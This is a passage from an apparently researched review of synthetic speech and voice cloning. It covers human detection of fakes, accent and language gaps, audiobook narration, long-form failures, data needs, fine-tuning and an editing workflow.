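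Longer clips probably help listeners. The clips in Barrington and colleagues' main tests averaged about five seconds, while a 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden lasted 40 seconds. Listeners did better on longer clips and on spontaneous speech. Because spontaneous answers also tended to be longer, the team ran a follow-up with 25 new clips and 30 new listeners. Median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted clips and 83% for clips that contained both.

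The follow-up was too small to separate the effects of length and spontaneity. An earlier study of college students, which Mai and colleagues describe as small, found that shorter clips were easier. Barrington and colleagues still suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. This is sensible advice, but they did not test it, since their listeners only heard recordings.

People seldom give a voice their full attention in daily life, which might make them easier to fool. Gohsen and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with 30 listeners and the cloned voices of newsreaders. They fine-tuned TorToiSe, by then an old system, on at least an hour of speech from each newsreader and cleaned up the output by hand. In half of the trials, listeners also watched a stream of digits and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1.

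Listeners' accuracy was 68% without the second task and 66% with it. The difference is not significant, but with 30 people the study could easily have missed a drop of several points. The distraction was also mild, as only 11 of the 30 found the task easier without it. Listeners varied more in how well they caught fakes when distracted, so the distraction may have hurt some and helped others.

When the same people heard voices over news footage that did not show the speaker, their accuracy rose to 75%. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that a second stimulus may help people concentrate. However, each person judged only eight videos, and the clips differed from those in the first experiment, so the voices may have been easier to judge.

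### Warnings and training

Short training helps a little. Mai and colleagues played five labelled fakes to half of their listeners before the test, which improved those listeners' results only slightly. Sun and colleagues describe a study in which undergraduates learned to listen for features such as pitch, pauses and audible breaths. Afterwards, the students gave fewer "unsure" answers and did better on clips that had puzzled them at first. This training may soon become outdated, because newer systems can produce the breaths and pauses that older ones lacked.

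In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) told some of their 47 listeners that an attacker was targeting a social media platform, and told others that they were evaluating a promising new technology. Some also saw a label vouching for the source of each clip. Neither the story nor the label had an overall effect on accuracy.

Erscoi and Kinnunen also report that listeners detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance levels, but this is partly a result of how they scored the responses. Listeners had to mark the parts of a clip that sounded artificial, and the researchers scored each fifth of a second separately. A listener who correctly suspected a ten-second fake but marked only one odd word would have scored about 5%.

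The same listeners rated synthetic and authentic clips differently on qualities such as how mechanical or expressive they sounded. As with the dominance ratings in Lavan and colleagues' study, listeners seemed to hear a difference but did not use it to judge correctly which clips were synthetic.

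## In what kinds of speech does a gap remain?

Most listening tests use short sentences in English or Mandarin, read aloud by people with common accents. Results under other conditions are uneven. Voice clones tend to sound less like the original speaker when that speaker has a strong regional accent. Systems also have trouble fitting a line to the surrounding conversation, reading codes and formulas aloud, and keeping their place in long texts. However, listeners have rated synthetic narrators about as highly as professional ones in short audiobook excerpts.

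### Strong accents

The best evidence on accents comes from Yang and colleagues' study of 20 standard and 20 heavily accented Mandarin speakers. They cloned each speaker's voice from about 20 seconds of speech with three commercial systems (ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice). They kept 67 of the 138 native speakers who completed the listening test, excluding those who had not worn headphones and those from the accented speakers' dialect regions, who might have found the accents easier to follow.

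Listeners rated each clone's similarity to the original from 1 to 5. With AnyVoice, the odds of a higher rating were about 3.7 times as great for a standard speaker's clone as for an accented speaker's, and with MiniMax about 3.4 times as great. ElevenLabs showed no clear difference between the two groups, but listeners gave its clones lower similarity ratings overall than the other systems' clones, so this result does not mean it preserved accents better.

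The systems probably weakened the accents, which would explain why the accented clones sounded less like the original speakers and why their intelligibility improved more. Yang and colleagues suggest this explanation but could not confirm it because they did not ask listeners how strong each accent was.

Part of the gain may be unrelated to accents. A press release from the scientific publisher AIP, *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026), describes experiments in which clones were up to 20% more intelligible than human voices in noise. The researchers, Patti Adank and Han Wang, found the same advantage with British, American and elderly listeners. They examined more than 100 acoustic measurements but could not identify the cause.

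Listeners heard a greater loss of likeness in clones of accented speakers, but speaker-recognition networks did not reliably detect it. In one network, the average distance between originals and clones was 0.416 for standard speakers and 0.491 for accented ones. But the accented speakers' own recordings also differed more from each other. After Yang and colleagues subtracted this ordinary variation, the distances were 0.079 and 0.074, respectively. None of the five networks they tried showed a significant difference between the groups after this adjustment.

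However, the standard speech came from a collection made for speech synthesis, while the accented speech came from a collection of conversations. Differences in speaking style or recording conditions, rather than accent, could therefore explain some of the loss of likeness.

### Queer and transgender voices

Speech collections also contain few recordings of some groups of people. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* points out that Common Voice reports almost no transgender contributors. The study tested six zero-shot models on "gender-expansive" speakers, meaning people who do not identify as cisgender, and on speakers from a general collection. Listeners rated how similar the clones were to the real person, from 0 to 100:

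| Model | Gender-expansive speakers | Other speakers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 74.7 | 67.8 | +6.9 |
| E2-TTS | 72.1 | 65.2 | +6.9 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 62.6 | 56.1 | +6.5 |
| Zonos | 46.8 | 50.1 | −3.3 |
| XTTS | 42.8 | 55.0 | −12.2 |
| LinaSpeech | 39.9 | 58.9 | −19.0 |

All the differences except the one for Zonos are statistically significant. Three models did better with gender-expansive speakers and two did worse, so the results do not show a general bias against these voices. But the choice of model mattered more for these speakers, with the best and worst models 35 points apart, compared with 18 points for the other speakers.

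Training data may explain the pattern. XTTS and LinaSpeech were trained on recordings of people reading aloud, while F5-TTS and E2-TTS were trained on spontaneous speech, which probably includes a wider range of voices. The study did not train the same model on both kinds of data, so this explanation is untested.

The listening test used only four speakers from each group, so one unusually easy or difficult voice could have shifted a group's average by several points. Listeners also did not rate a second real recording of each speaker, so readers can compare the two groups' scores but cannot tell how far either group was from a perfect likeness.

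Automatic measures gave conflicting results. For Zonos, the gender-expansive clones scored closer to their originals with one speaker-recognition network, the other group's clones scored closer with a second, and there was no significant difference with a third. UTMOS, which predicts quality rather than likeness, gave gender-expansive speakers lower scores with all six models.

### Why a good sentence can be wrong in its paragraph

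A sentence such as "Anna paid for the tickets" can be read aloud naturally in several ways. If someone has just said that Tom paid, the stress belongs on "Anna". If someone has just said that Anna got the tickets for free, it belongs on "paid". Either reading sounds human in isolation but would be wrong in the other conversation.

*Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of automatic speech evaluation, similarly defines stress as emphasis that depends on how a speaker organises information. Its definition of intonation includes signals that a topic is changing or that a speaker is about to finish. Listeners who hear only one sentence can't judge whether these signals are right.

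*Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice* (Iribe and Kumar, 2025) reports a test of a speech model from Sesame, a company that develops conversational voices. The model uses the text and audio of earlier turns to generate the next one. Listeners compared its speech with recordings of professional actors from Expresso, a collection of expressive speech, and chose the version that felt more like human speech. When they heard the clips without any context, they had no clear preference.

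In a second test, listeners also received the previous 90 seconds of the conversation and chose the more appropriate continuation. This time they consistently preferred the human recordings. Eighty people took part and rated about 15 examples each.

Listeners answered different questions in the two tests, so the added context may not explain the whole change. The tests also covered only one system, from February 2025. Still, the results suggest that synthetic speech can tie with human speech on isolated clips and yet differ from it in conversation. The commercial services that matched the Expresso actors in the human fooling rate study did so on single clips.

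Systems that use more context can do better. *Audiobook-CC* (2025) describes a system that takes the surrounding passage into account. Listeners rated its chapters 4.13 ± 0.09 out of 5, compared with 3.88 ± 0.07 for CosyVoice 2. For dialogue, the scores were 3.93 and 3.84, a difference within the margin of error. The systems also differ in other ways, so context probably explains only part of the higher score for chapters.

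### Emotion and laughter

Synthetic emotional speech can sound human and still be less appealing. According to the Max Planck Society's *How attractive do AI voices sound?* (2025), listeners often mistook synthetic voices for human ones but generally found them less attractive. They preferred cheerful voices to sad or angry ones, whether the speech was human or synthetic.

There is little direct evidence on how closely synthetic laughter resembles human laughter. *Toward Natural Emotional Text-To-Speech System with Fine-Grained Non-Verbal Expression Control* (2026) describes a test in which 15 people compared synthetic speech with and without sounds such as laughter and cheering. This kind of test can show whether a laugh makes a voice sound happier, but not whether listeners would mistake the laugh for a person's.

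### Audiobook narration

Audiobooks demand more of a voice than short sentences do, because the narrator has to set a mood and distinguish the characters. Even so, Ahrens-Schwabe, Kosch and colleagues (2026), in *Who cares about artificial intelligence?*, found only "minute" differences in how listeners evaluated professional and synthetic narrators. The synthetic voices did not fare particularly worse in passages with direct speech.

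In *AI Voices and The Audiobook*, Ahrens-Schwabe and Kosch (2025) randomly divided 500 audiobook listeners into four groups, which heard either human narrators or ElevenLabs voices. They told half of the listeners that the voice was synthetic, whether or not it was. Each person rated four one-minute excerpts. Listeners' beliefs about the voice did not noticeably change how the human and synthetic narrators compared.

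This is strong evidence that a synthetic narrator can satisfy people for a minute at a time. But a novel lasts for hours, and a pattern that is pleasant at first may become tiresome, which a one-minute excerpt would not reveal. In *I Know You're Listening* (2025), a study of robot voices, one participant said that a storytelling voice "was interesting at first but became boring over time", though a single comment is weak evidence.

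Spoken, an audiobook company that gives each character a different synthetic voice, has reported an even better result. In May 2026, the survey company SSRS played excerpts from a science fiction thriller to 1,005 American fiction listeners. Some heard Spoken's production, and others heard one professional narrator. For scenes with several characters, 61% of Spoken's listeners viewed the narration favourably, compared with 53% of those who heard the human narrator. The human narrator scored higher for the other passages.

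Spoken commissioned the survey, and the comparison favoured its product. One person played every character in the human version, while Spoken used a full cast, so listeners may have just liked having more voices. A human cast would have been a fairer comparison. SSRS also asked whether the narration was human, and 61% of those who heard the synthetic version thought it was, compared with 65% of those who heard the real narrator. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error for that difference is roughly 6 points, so the survey does not show that listeners could tell the two apart.

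Some publishers still use clones sparingly. Weber reports in *From cloning romance authors to YouTube piracy, AI is transforming audiobooks* that the Australian publisher Bolinda plans to use a clone of the late novelist Barbara Cartland's voice only at the beginning and end of her audiobooks. Human narrators will read the text of the books.

### Numbers, codes and names

Current systems still misread many expressions that people do not pronounce as written, such as "€99.99", "V3.2.1" and "CRISPR". Xiang and colleagues tested 1,375 Chinese and English examples. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared a transcript of each reading with a list of acceptable answers. The table gives the percentage that each system read correctly in English:

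| System | All | Numbers, dates and times | Money | Acronyms | Codes and addresses | Formulas and units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 65.7 | 78.2 | 82.8 | 59.4 | 61.5 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 60.5 | 78.7 | 63.0 | 63.3 | 47.1 | 44.1 |
| CosyVoice 3 | 54.2 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 55.5 | 37.4 | 32.2 |
| VoxCPM2 | 48.6 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 58.6 | 42.0 | 25.2 |
| Dots.TTS | 46.9 | 67.7 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 31.0 | 27.5 |
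| LongCat-AudioDiT | 7.4 | 3.6 | 10.0 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |

Xiang and colleagues developed both the test and the system that did best on it, but even that system failed on about a third of the examples. LongCat-AudioDiT, which did well on the Seed-TTS test, failed on almost all of them. Good results on ordinary sentences therefore do not show that a system can read an invoice or a technical manual. Software that spells out such expressions beforehand can help.

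Commercial services make similar mistakes. *CN-NewsTTS Bench* (Luo, 2026) gave seven of them Chinese news-style sentences and used three speech recognisers to check how they read 992 expressions. Volcano, the best, read 87.9% correctly, while AWS read 24.4% correctly.

The services had the most trouble with sports scores. A newsreader would read "96-91" as the Chinese equivalent of "96 against 91", but many services read it as a range, "96 to 91". Google, MiniMax, MiMo and AWS got none of the 224 scores right, while Volcano got 99.6% right. The difference suggests that the problem is solvable and that some companies had not dealt with this convention.

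Brand names that mix Chinese characters with Latin letters or digits were hard for every service, and none got more than 48.4% right. Some of those failures may be due to the speech recognisers, which could not determine whether 42% of the brand names were spoken correctly. Luo's main score counts such undetermined cases as failures, so Azure, for example, scored 75.6% with no confirmed mistakes. Luo also built the sentences from templates to include many difficult expressions, so the error rates for ordinary news would probably be lower.

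Listeners notice this kind of problem too. For VoiceArena's *What 44,000 Human Votes Reveal About Where Text-to-Speech Models Actually Fail* (2026), people compared pairs of clips from nine systems in six languages and flagged any faults. Customer-support text, which contains many booking references and payment codes, had the highest defect rate of the four categories, at 52.2%.

### Long passages

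Several current systems become unreliable when they have to read a long text in one go. Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, used 144 texts from customer-support calls and generated each one ten times. The first figure in each cell is the average word error rate, and the figure in brackets is for the worst of the ten attempts:

| Length of text | Smaller Qwen3-TTS model | Larger Qwen3-TTS model |
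|---|---|---|
| Under 500 words | 2.7% (5.4%) | 2.6% (5.0%) |
| 500 to 1,000 words | 3.5% (6.5%) | 4.5% (11.9%) |
| 1,000 to 1,500 words | 4.2% (11.2%) | 15.6% (45.7%) |
| Over 1,500 words | 16.6% (35.2%) | 29.9% (47.8%) |

Most of the increase came from skips, where the system left out at least ten words in a row, and hallucinations, where it produced a run of at least 20 wrong or added words. The model skipped text when its attention mechanism jumped ahead and hallucinated when the mechanism got stuck. Unlike Tacotron 2, Qwen3-TTS has no built-in record of its progress through the text, so it has to learn to follow the text on its own.

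Wang, Durmuş and colleagues added software that tracks the model's position in the text. When it detects a failure, it restarts from where the problem began, temporarily forcing the attention to follow the text in order. For texts of over 1,500 words, this cut the smaller model's average error rate from 16.6% to 2.9%. It worked less well for VoxCPM2. Beyond 1,300 words, the share of attempts with a skip or hallucination fell only from 70% to 57%.

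Long reference clips caused failures too. The share of the smaller model's clones with a word error rate above 30% rose from 5% with less than 15 seconds of reference audio to 26% with nearly two minutes. In the worst cases, the voice briefly changed into someone else's or became badly distorted. An average similarity score for the whole clip can hide such moments.

Other systems fail much sooner. Xiang and colleagues gave several models English passages of about 450 words, which take less than three minutes to read. The word error rate was 47.9% for Dots.TTS and 38.8% for CosyVoice 3, but only 3.0% for VoxCPM2. On the short sentences of the Seed-TTS test, all three had rates of about 2% or less.

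One reason is that a model may never have trained on such long recordings. *Speaking Longer Than Learned* (2026) reports that the word error rate of one model, VoXtream2, rose from 2.7% in the first ten seconds to 11.2% between 40 and 50 seconds. The increase was sharpest near the length of the training recordings. Similarity to the speaker also fell, from 0.760 to 0.695.

Splitting a text into short pieces avoids most of these errors, but the delivery can sound inconsistent between pieces. Automatic checks can find some of the errors afterwards, but they also raise false alarms. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) flags clips that are suspiciously long for their text. Two of its authors listened to 100 flagged clips and found repeated, skipped or invented words in only 54.

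### Differences between languages

A system that works well in English may be much less reliable in another language. VoiceArena's listeners flagged extra words in 1.4% of English clips from xAI's Grok TTS, but in 18.0% of its Arabic clips. They called Microsoft's voice unnatural or robotic in 13.2% of English clips and 42.6% of Japanese clips. But systems don't always do worse outside English. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS did better against its competitors in Japanese than in English.

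Arabic and Japanese have plenty of recorded speech, but there is less evidence on languages with fewer recordings. When Xiang and colleagues tested cloning in 16 languages, ElevenLabs' older v3 model had a word error rate of 3.6% in English and 12.8% in Tagalog. Such comparisons are rough because the speech recognisers used to count the errors also make more mistakes in some languages. In French, for example, every system had a rate of at least 8.7%.

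Comparing systems within one language is more informative. In Vietnamese, MiniMax had a word error rate of 1.6%, VoxCPM2 had 5.0% and Dots.TTS had 12.3%. In English, the same three systems had error rates between 3.5% and 6.2%. Systems with similar results in English therefore may not be equally good in Vietnamese.

Difficult text adds to the problem. In *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three systems in Thai, Vietnamese, Swahili and Indonesian. Numbers, names, long sentences and foreign words caused failures that short, ordinary sentences did not fully reveal, and each system had different weaknesses. They note that languages with fewer resources often lack good pronunciation dictionaries and software for writing numbers out as words.

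Emotional speech may also require training data in the target language. *LuxEmo* (2026) tested emotional speech in Luxembourgish with 20 native listeners. Its results suggest that models built for German, a closely related language, miss some of the ways Luxembourgish speakers express feeling. The test was too small to establish how much training on Luxembourgish helps.

Cloning a voice into a different language can cause further errors. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, MiniMax had an error rate of 6.4% in Japanese when the reference clip was in Korean, but 30.7% when the clip was in Chinese. Chinese and Japanese share many written characters, so the system may have read some of them with their Chinese pronunciations.

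### Sound, interpretation and reliability

A voice can fall short because it sounds artificial, because it delivers the words in an unsuitable way, or because it says the wrong words. VoiceArena's counts give a rough idea of how often listeners notice each problem and how much it matters to them. The grouping in this table is approximate, and a clip can have several faults:

| Type of gap | Fault | Share of clips with the fault | Share of those clips that won their comparison |
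|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Unnatural or robotic voice | 19.0% | 10.5% |
| Sound | Noise or distortion | 4.2% | 17.1% |
| Interpretation | Irregular pacing | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Reliability | Mild mispronunciation | 18.3% | 18.1% |
| Reliability | Severe mispronunciation | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| Reliability | Extra words | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| Reliability | Missing words | 4.6% | 10.2% |

Clips without a flagged fault won 45.1% of the time, with ties counted as not winning. Clips with severe mispronunciations or extra words won even less often than clips with a robotic voice. VoiceArena did not include human recordings, so the table does not show how often listeners would have flagged a real person's speech. The votes also predate Eleven v4 and Google's current cloning models.

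The figures probably understate problems of interpretation. Listeners heard single sentences, so they could notice an odd pause but not that a line was too cheerful for the scene. To notice such mistakes, they would need to hear the surrounding conversation or story.

Reliability is hard to measure with a small sample, however good the listeners are. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake in one sentence in 100, at random. A test of 20 sentences would have an 82% chance of containing none (0.99²⁰), but an audiobook of 5,000 sentences would contain about 50.

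## How much data and adjustment does a good clone need?

A few seconds of speech are now enough to clone a voice, but people who want a dependable clone usually supply more. ElevenLabs recommends one or two minutes for its quick method and two to three hours for its best one. Somebody also has to prepare the text, listen to the results and replace the bad ones.

### General speech and target speech

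Developers train a general model on speech from many people, and users then supply speech from the person they want to clone. Tacotron 2 was instead trained from scratch on 24.6 hours of speech from one person, so it had to learn everything from those recordings, including how to pronounce "th" and where that speaker paused for breath.

Training on many speakers together reduced the amount of speech needed from each one. Zen, Dang and colleagues (2019) describe in *LibriTTS* a collection of 585 hours of audiobook recordings by 2,456 readers, the largest they knew of for speech synthesis. They trained one model on the cleaner 245 hours. A typical reader in the collection contributed about 15 minutes, yet the six voices they tested averaged 4.20 for naturalness, against 4.58 for real recordings.

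| Year | System | General training speech | Speech from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Tacotron 2 | None | 24.6 hours |
| 2018 | Baidu's whole-model adaptation | 820 hours | About 30 seconds |
| 2019 | LibriTTS model | 245 hours | About 15 minutes, as part of the general training |
| 2023 | VALL-E | 60,000 hours | 3 seconds |
| 2026 | Qwen3-TTS | More than 5 million hours | 3 seconds |

Baidu used less speech per person than the LibriTTS model did, but its clones did not sound very natural. Clones made from a few seconds of speech became convincing only after the general training data had grown to tens of thousands of hours.

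A short clip leaves out most of the information a system needs. Each speech sound changes a little with its neighbours, and English has roughly 40 sounds, which can form about 1,600 ordered pairs. At ten sounds a second, a three-second clip contains at most 29 of those pairs, or about 2%. The general model has to supply the rest from its training on other people's voices. If the clip has no "sh", the model can still produce a plausible one, because it has trained on many similar voices saying "sh".

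Adaptation works better when the general training covers several voices. *Unseen Speaker and Language Adaptation for Lightweight Text-To-Speech with Adapters* (2025) trained one small model on several Spanish speakers and another on just one, then adapted both to a British English speaker. The single-speaker model adapted less well.

Training datasets grew partly because standards for the data fell. Zen and colleagues started one part of their collection with 262,107 sentences and kept 116,500. They dropped 78,058 because the text and audio did not match exactly, and 65,718 because of noise. VALL-E's developers could use far more speech because they tolerated errors in the transcripts.

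### What more speech from the person adds

In zero-shot cloning, extra audio soon stops helping. ElevenLabs says more than two or three minutes brings little improvement and can make a clone less stable. It reports excellent results from 30 seconds of audio and worse ones from ten minutes. These are the company's observations rather than a controlled test, but they fit the finding that Qwen3-TTS failed more often with long reference clips.

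Fine-tuning can use much more speech, and the main benefit is greater expressive range. A minute of calm narration doesn't show how the speaker sounds when angry, so a zero-shot system has to estimate this. ElevenLabs says its instant clones are less consistent in styles that differ from the clip. It also recommends fine-tuning for very distinctive voices and accents that were rare in the general training data.

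For many other voices, fine-tuning has become less necessary. *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025) describes fine-tuning XTTS and StyleTTS 2 on one to three hours of speech per person. Without it, both models struggled to match the speakers' voices. Newer models, including F5-TTS and CosyVoice 2, did much better from a single clip. In Lavan and colleagues' tests, ElevenLabs' instant clones were judged human about as often as real people were.

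### Instant and professional cloning

ElevenLabs sells both methods, and its guides describe the differences:

| | Instant cloning | Professional cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Uses the recording as a reference each time it generates speech | Fine-tunes the model on the recordings |
| Minimum audio | 10 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Recommended audio | 1 to 2 minutes | 2 to 3 hours |
| Waiting time | Almost none | Usually 3 to 6 hours, sometimes up to 24 |
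| Main weakness | Unusual voices, rare accents and styles missing from the clip | Needs long, clean and consistent recordings |

ElevenLabs' *Professional Voice Cloning* recommends recording in a room with little echo, and suggests hanging up a thick duvet if no studio is available. The speaker should sit about 20 centimetres from the microphone, behind a filter that softens bursts of air from sounds like "p". The average level should be between −23 and −18 decibels, with peaks no higher than −3, so that the speech is clear but not distorted. A suitable microphone and audio interface together cost $300 to $500.

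The speaker's performance matters as much as the equipment. ElevenLabs advises customers to record in the style they want the clone to use and to keep to that style throughout, so someone who wants a clone to narrate audiobooks should read from a book. The model also copies long pauses and every "um", so customers may want to edit these from the recording first.

Better models make clean recordings more important. ElevenLabs warns that Eleven v4 reproduces background noise and distortion more faithfully than its earlier models. A setting called Clone Strength controls how closely the output follows the recordings. The company recommends 0% for most uses, because a slightly smoothed voice often sounds better, and suggests 50% for unusual accents.

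ElevenLabs calls professional clones "virtually indistinguishable" from the original voice, but its guides cite no listening test that compares them with instant clones. The extra recording is easiest to justify for a distinctive voice or one that will be used for many hours of varied text.

Microsoft has offered a similar choice. An undated copy of *Custom neural voice lite* lists 20 to 50 recorded utterances for a demonstration voice and 300 to 2,000 for a professional one. Training takes less than one hour of computing for the demonstration voice and about 20 to 40 hours for the professional one.

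### Full and low-rank fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to some of them. If W is the grid of numbers in one layer, the adapted layer uses

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, then B has 1,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 1,000 columns. The factor α sets the strength of the correction. With r = 8, B and A together contain 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. Their product can still change every number in W, but the changes must be combinations of eight patterns. This saves memory and limits how far the model can move from its general training.

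Both methods can overfit. Engineers usually guard against this by setting aside some of the speaker's recordings, measuring the model's loss on them during training, and stopping when that loss starts to rise.

This check can miss a decline in sound quality. Purwar and Choudhary (2026), in *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises*, applied LoRA to NeuTTS, an open system with a small language model, for six audiobook readers. The loss on the set-aside recordings kept falling for all six. But a network that predicts MOS gave some of the resulting clones lower scores than before:

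| Speech used for fine-tuning | Predicted MOS before | Predicted MOS after 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 hours | 3.83 | 3.86 |
| 3.9 hours | 3.72 | 4.14 |
| 3.9 hours | 3.68 | 3.82 |
| 13.7 hours | 3.67 | 3.66 |
| 17.6 hours | 3.66 | 3.39 |
| 18.5 hours | 3.65 | 3.23 |

The speakers with the most data did worst, although Purwar and Choudhary report that similarity improved for all six. They argue that variety matters more than quantity, and that LoRA amplified noise and other flaws in the more uniform recordings. This would also explain the misleading loss, because the set-aside recordings presumably had the same flaws, and a model that learned to reproduce them would predict those recordings better.

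The experiment can't show that variety was the cause. The three speakers with more data came from a different collection with much longer clips, so several things changed at once. The scores are also averages of just five attempts at one sentence, and no human listeners were involved.

Neither full fine-tuning nor LoRA was clearly better. The comparison covered only two speakers, and each method did better on one. Sampling tokens more conservatively raised the worst clone's score from 3.23 to 3.46 but lowered the best clone's from 4.14 to 4.05.

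### Replacing recordings with synthetic speech

If a person has recorded only a few sentences, a zero-shot system can clone the voice and produce more training material. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ZeSTA* with 14 speakers, eight from LibriTTS and six from their own collection. They kept 10% of each person's training sentences (about 13 to 38) and used Fish-Speech or CosyVoice 2 to generate the other 90% in a cloned voice. They then fine-tuned VITS, a much smaller model that needs less computing power to run.

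These are the results with Fish-Speech, measured by software:

| Training speech | LibriTTS similarity | LibriTTS WER | Own collection, similarity | Own collection, WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real recordings | 0.832 | 13.6% | 0.840 | 10.4% |
| 10% of the real recordings | 0.818 | 12.5% | 0.813 | 11.0% |
| 10% real and 90% synthetic, simply mixed | 0.765 | 10.3% | 0.764 | 9.4% |
| 10% real and 90% synthetic, with ZeSTA | 0.815 | 10.6% | 0.799 | 9.6% |

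Simply mixing the synthetic speech into the training data made the words clearer but the voice less like the speaker's. The synthetic LibriTTS clips scored only 0.763 for similarity to the real speakers, and the model trained on the mixture scored 0.765, so it had in effect learned to copy the synthetic voices.

ZeSTA labels each training clip as real or synthetic. The model learns to generate speech from the text and this label, and users always set the label to "real" when they generate speech. The model can learn pronunciation from all the clips while keeping the real and synthetic versions of the voice separate. Choi and colleagues also repeated each real sentence three times, which raised the real share of the training examples from 10% to 25%.

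This recovered about 94% of the lost similarity for the LibriTTS speakers and 71% for the others. Similarity never rose above the level reached with the few real recordings alone, so the synthetic speech did not add information about the person's voice. Adding it made the words clearer and, for the team's own collection, the speech more natural. In that collection, 18 listeners rated naturalness at 3.58 ± 0.38 with ZeSTA and 2.85 ± 0.47 with only the few real recordings. On LibriTTS, the difference in naturalness was within the margin of error.

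Listeners also judged ZeSTA's voice closer to the speaker's than the simple mixture's in 71% of comparisons on LibriTTS and 67% on the other collection.

Choi and colleagues then tried synthetic speech from a different person of the same gender. The word error rate on LibriTTS fell only from 12.5% to 12.4%, whereas speech in the right voice brought it down to 10.9% under the same conditions. The gain therefore did not come simply from adding clean synthetic audio.

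### Adapting a large system to four speakers

Fine-tuning on one person can make a model forget skills that are absent from that person's recordings, such as speaking another language. Xiang and colleagues try to prevent this when they adapt Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS. They first train its language model and flow-matching network together, in several rounds. Each round combines all of the target's speech with an equal duration of general speech, which changes from round to round. They then freeze the language model and train only the flow-matching network on the target's speech, to refine the voice and local prosody.

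They adapted the system to four anonymous speakers and compared it with adapted versions of CosyVoice 3 on the Seed-TTS sentences:

| Speaker | English WER, CosyVoice 3 | English WER, Qwen-Audio | Chinese character error rate, CosyVoice 3 | Chinese character error rate, Qwen-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.02% | 1.79% | 1.25% | 1.07% |
| B | 1.96% | 1.60% | 1.23% | 0.99% |
| C | 2.07% | 1.69% | 1.22% | 0.95% |
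| D | 2.04% | 1.51% | 1.14% | 0.90% |

Qwen-Audio made fewer errors for every speaker. Before adaptation, its error rates were 1.54% in English and 0.84% in Chinese, so adaptation reduced accuracy only slightly. Xiang and colleagues report only error rates for these voices, so the results do not show whether adaptation made the clones more natural or more like the speakers. They also do not say how much speech they used for each person.

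### Choosing and cleaning the clip

Old interviews, phone messages and home videos often have noise or echo, and removing it can also remove part of the voice. In Xiang and colleagues' tests with noisy clips, MiniMax's cleaning option raised predicted quality from 3.46 to 3.73 but lowered similarity from 0.667 to 0.638. Some of that drop may come from how similarity was measured. The researchers had no clean recordings of the speakers, so they compared the clones with the noisy clips, which a clone without the noise will resemble less.

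Cleaning sometimes increases similarity rather than reducing it. With echoing clips, cleaning cut the word error rate of ElevenLabs' older v3 model from 1.75% to 0.58% and raised similarity from 0.415 to 0.444. A user with a poor recording can compare clones made from the original and cleaned versions by ear.

ElevenLabs advises using a few clips with consistent sound and tone rather than adding poorer ones to get more audio. It also recommends long, continuous samples, because a voice made from short fragments may speak unnaturally fast.

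### Preparing the text and directing the delivery

Current systems misread many numbers and abbreviations, so users often spell these out in advance. ElevenLabs' *Best practices* gives the example of "$1,000,000", which the company's small Flash v2.5 model reads as "one thousand thousand dollars". A language model or a set of rules can spell out most amounts, times and abbreviations. A person has to decide how to read some text, such as the date "01/02/2023", which means 2 January in the United States and 1 February in Britain.

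Users can add names to a pronunciation dictionary, a list of words with their replacements. An entry can respell a word, such as "Cloffton" for the surname "Claughton", or give its sounds in a phonetic alphabet. According to ElevenLabs' *Pronunciation dictionaries*, models that don't support phonetic entries skip them and use their default pronunciation, so the user might only discover the problem by listening.

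Users can also direct Eleven v4's delivery with short instructions in square brackets, such as "whispers" or "sarcastic". Capital letters add emphasis, and an ellipsis adds a pause. The instructions work best when the voice's recordings include that kind of delivery. The model sometimes produces a sound effect instead of following the instruction.

Xiang and colleagues tested how well three systems followed instructions about emotion, speed and volume in cloned voices. Qwen-Audio scored highest in English, with 80 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro again did the scoring, and its scores matched people's judgments on only 70% of the simple instructions that the researchers checked.

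Because the output varies, users often generate several takes of a passage and keep the best. If 70% of takes were acceptable, a book of 1,000 paragraphs would need about 1,430 takes (1,000/0.7). This assumes that faults occur at random, but a mispronounced name may recur in every take until someone corrects the text or the pronunciation dictionary.

ElevenLabs' Stability setting also affects how much adjustment a clone needs. Lower values make the speech livelier but usually require more attempts, while higher values make it more consistent but can sound monotonous.

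### One paragraph from script to finished audio

Suppose an audiobook editor has to produce this paragraph in a cloned voice: "On 3/4/1921, Dr. Claughton paid £1,200 for the house on Mill St. 'It's mine now,' she whispered." With the tools that ElevenLabs' *ElevenCreative Studio* describes, the work might go like this:

1. The editor checks that the story uses British dates and changes the first sentence to "On the third of April, nineteen twenty-one, Doctor Claughton paid one thousand two hundred pounds for the house on Mill Street."
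2. She adds "Claughton" to the dictionary. Entries are case-sensitive, so a chapter title that reads "CLAUGHTON" needs its own entry.
3. She puts the instruction "whispers" before the quotation and generates the paragraph.
4. She listens while following the text. The date and name are right, but the whisper sounds like ordinary speech.
5. She selects the quotation and generates it again. Studio can replace a single word, but ElevenLabs' *Can I regenerate individual words in Studio?* recommends redoing a whole phrase or sentence.
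6. She compares the takes, which Studio keeps in a history, and can restore an earlier one. If none works, she records the line herself. A feature called Actor Mode then copies her delivery into the cloned voice, along with her accent.
7. She shortens a long pause, plays the paragraph together with the ones around it, and locks it against accidental changes.

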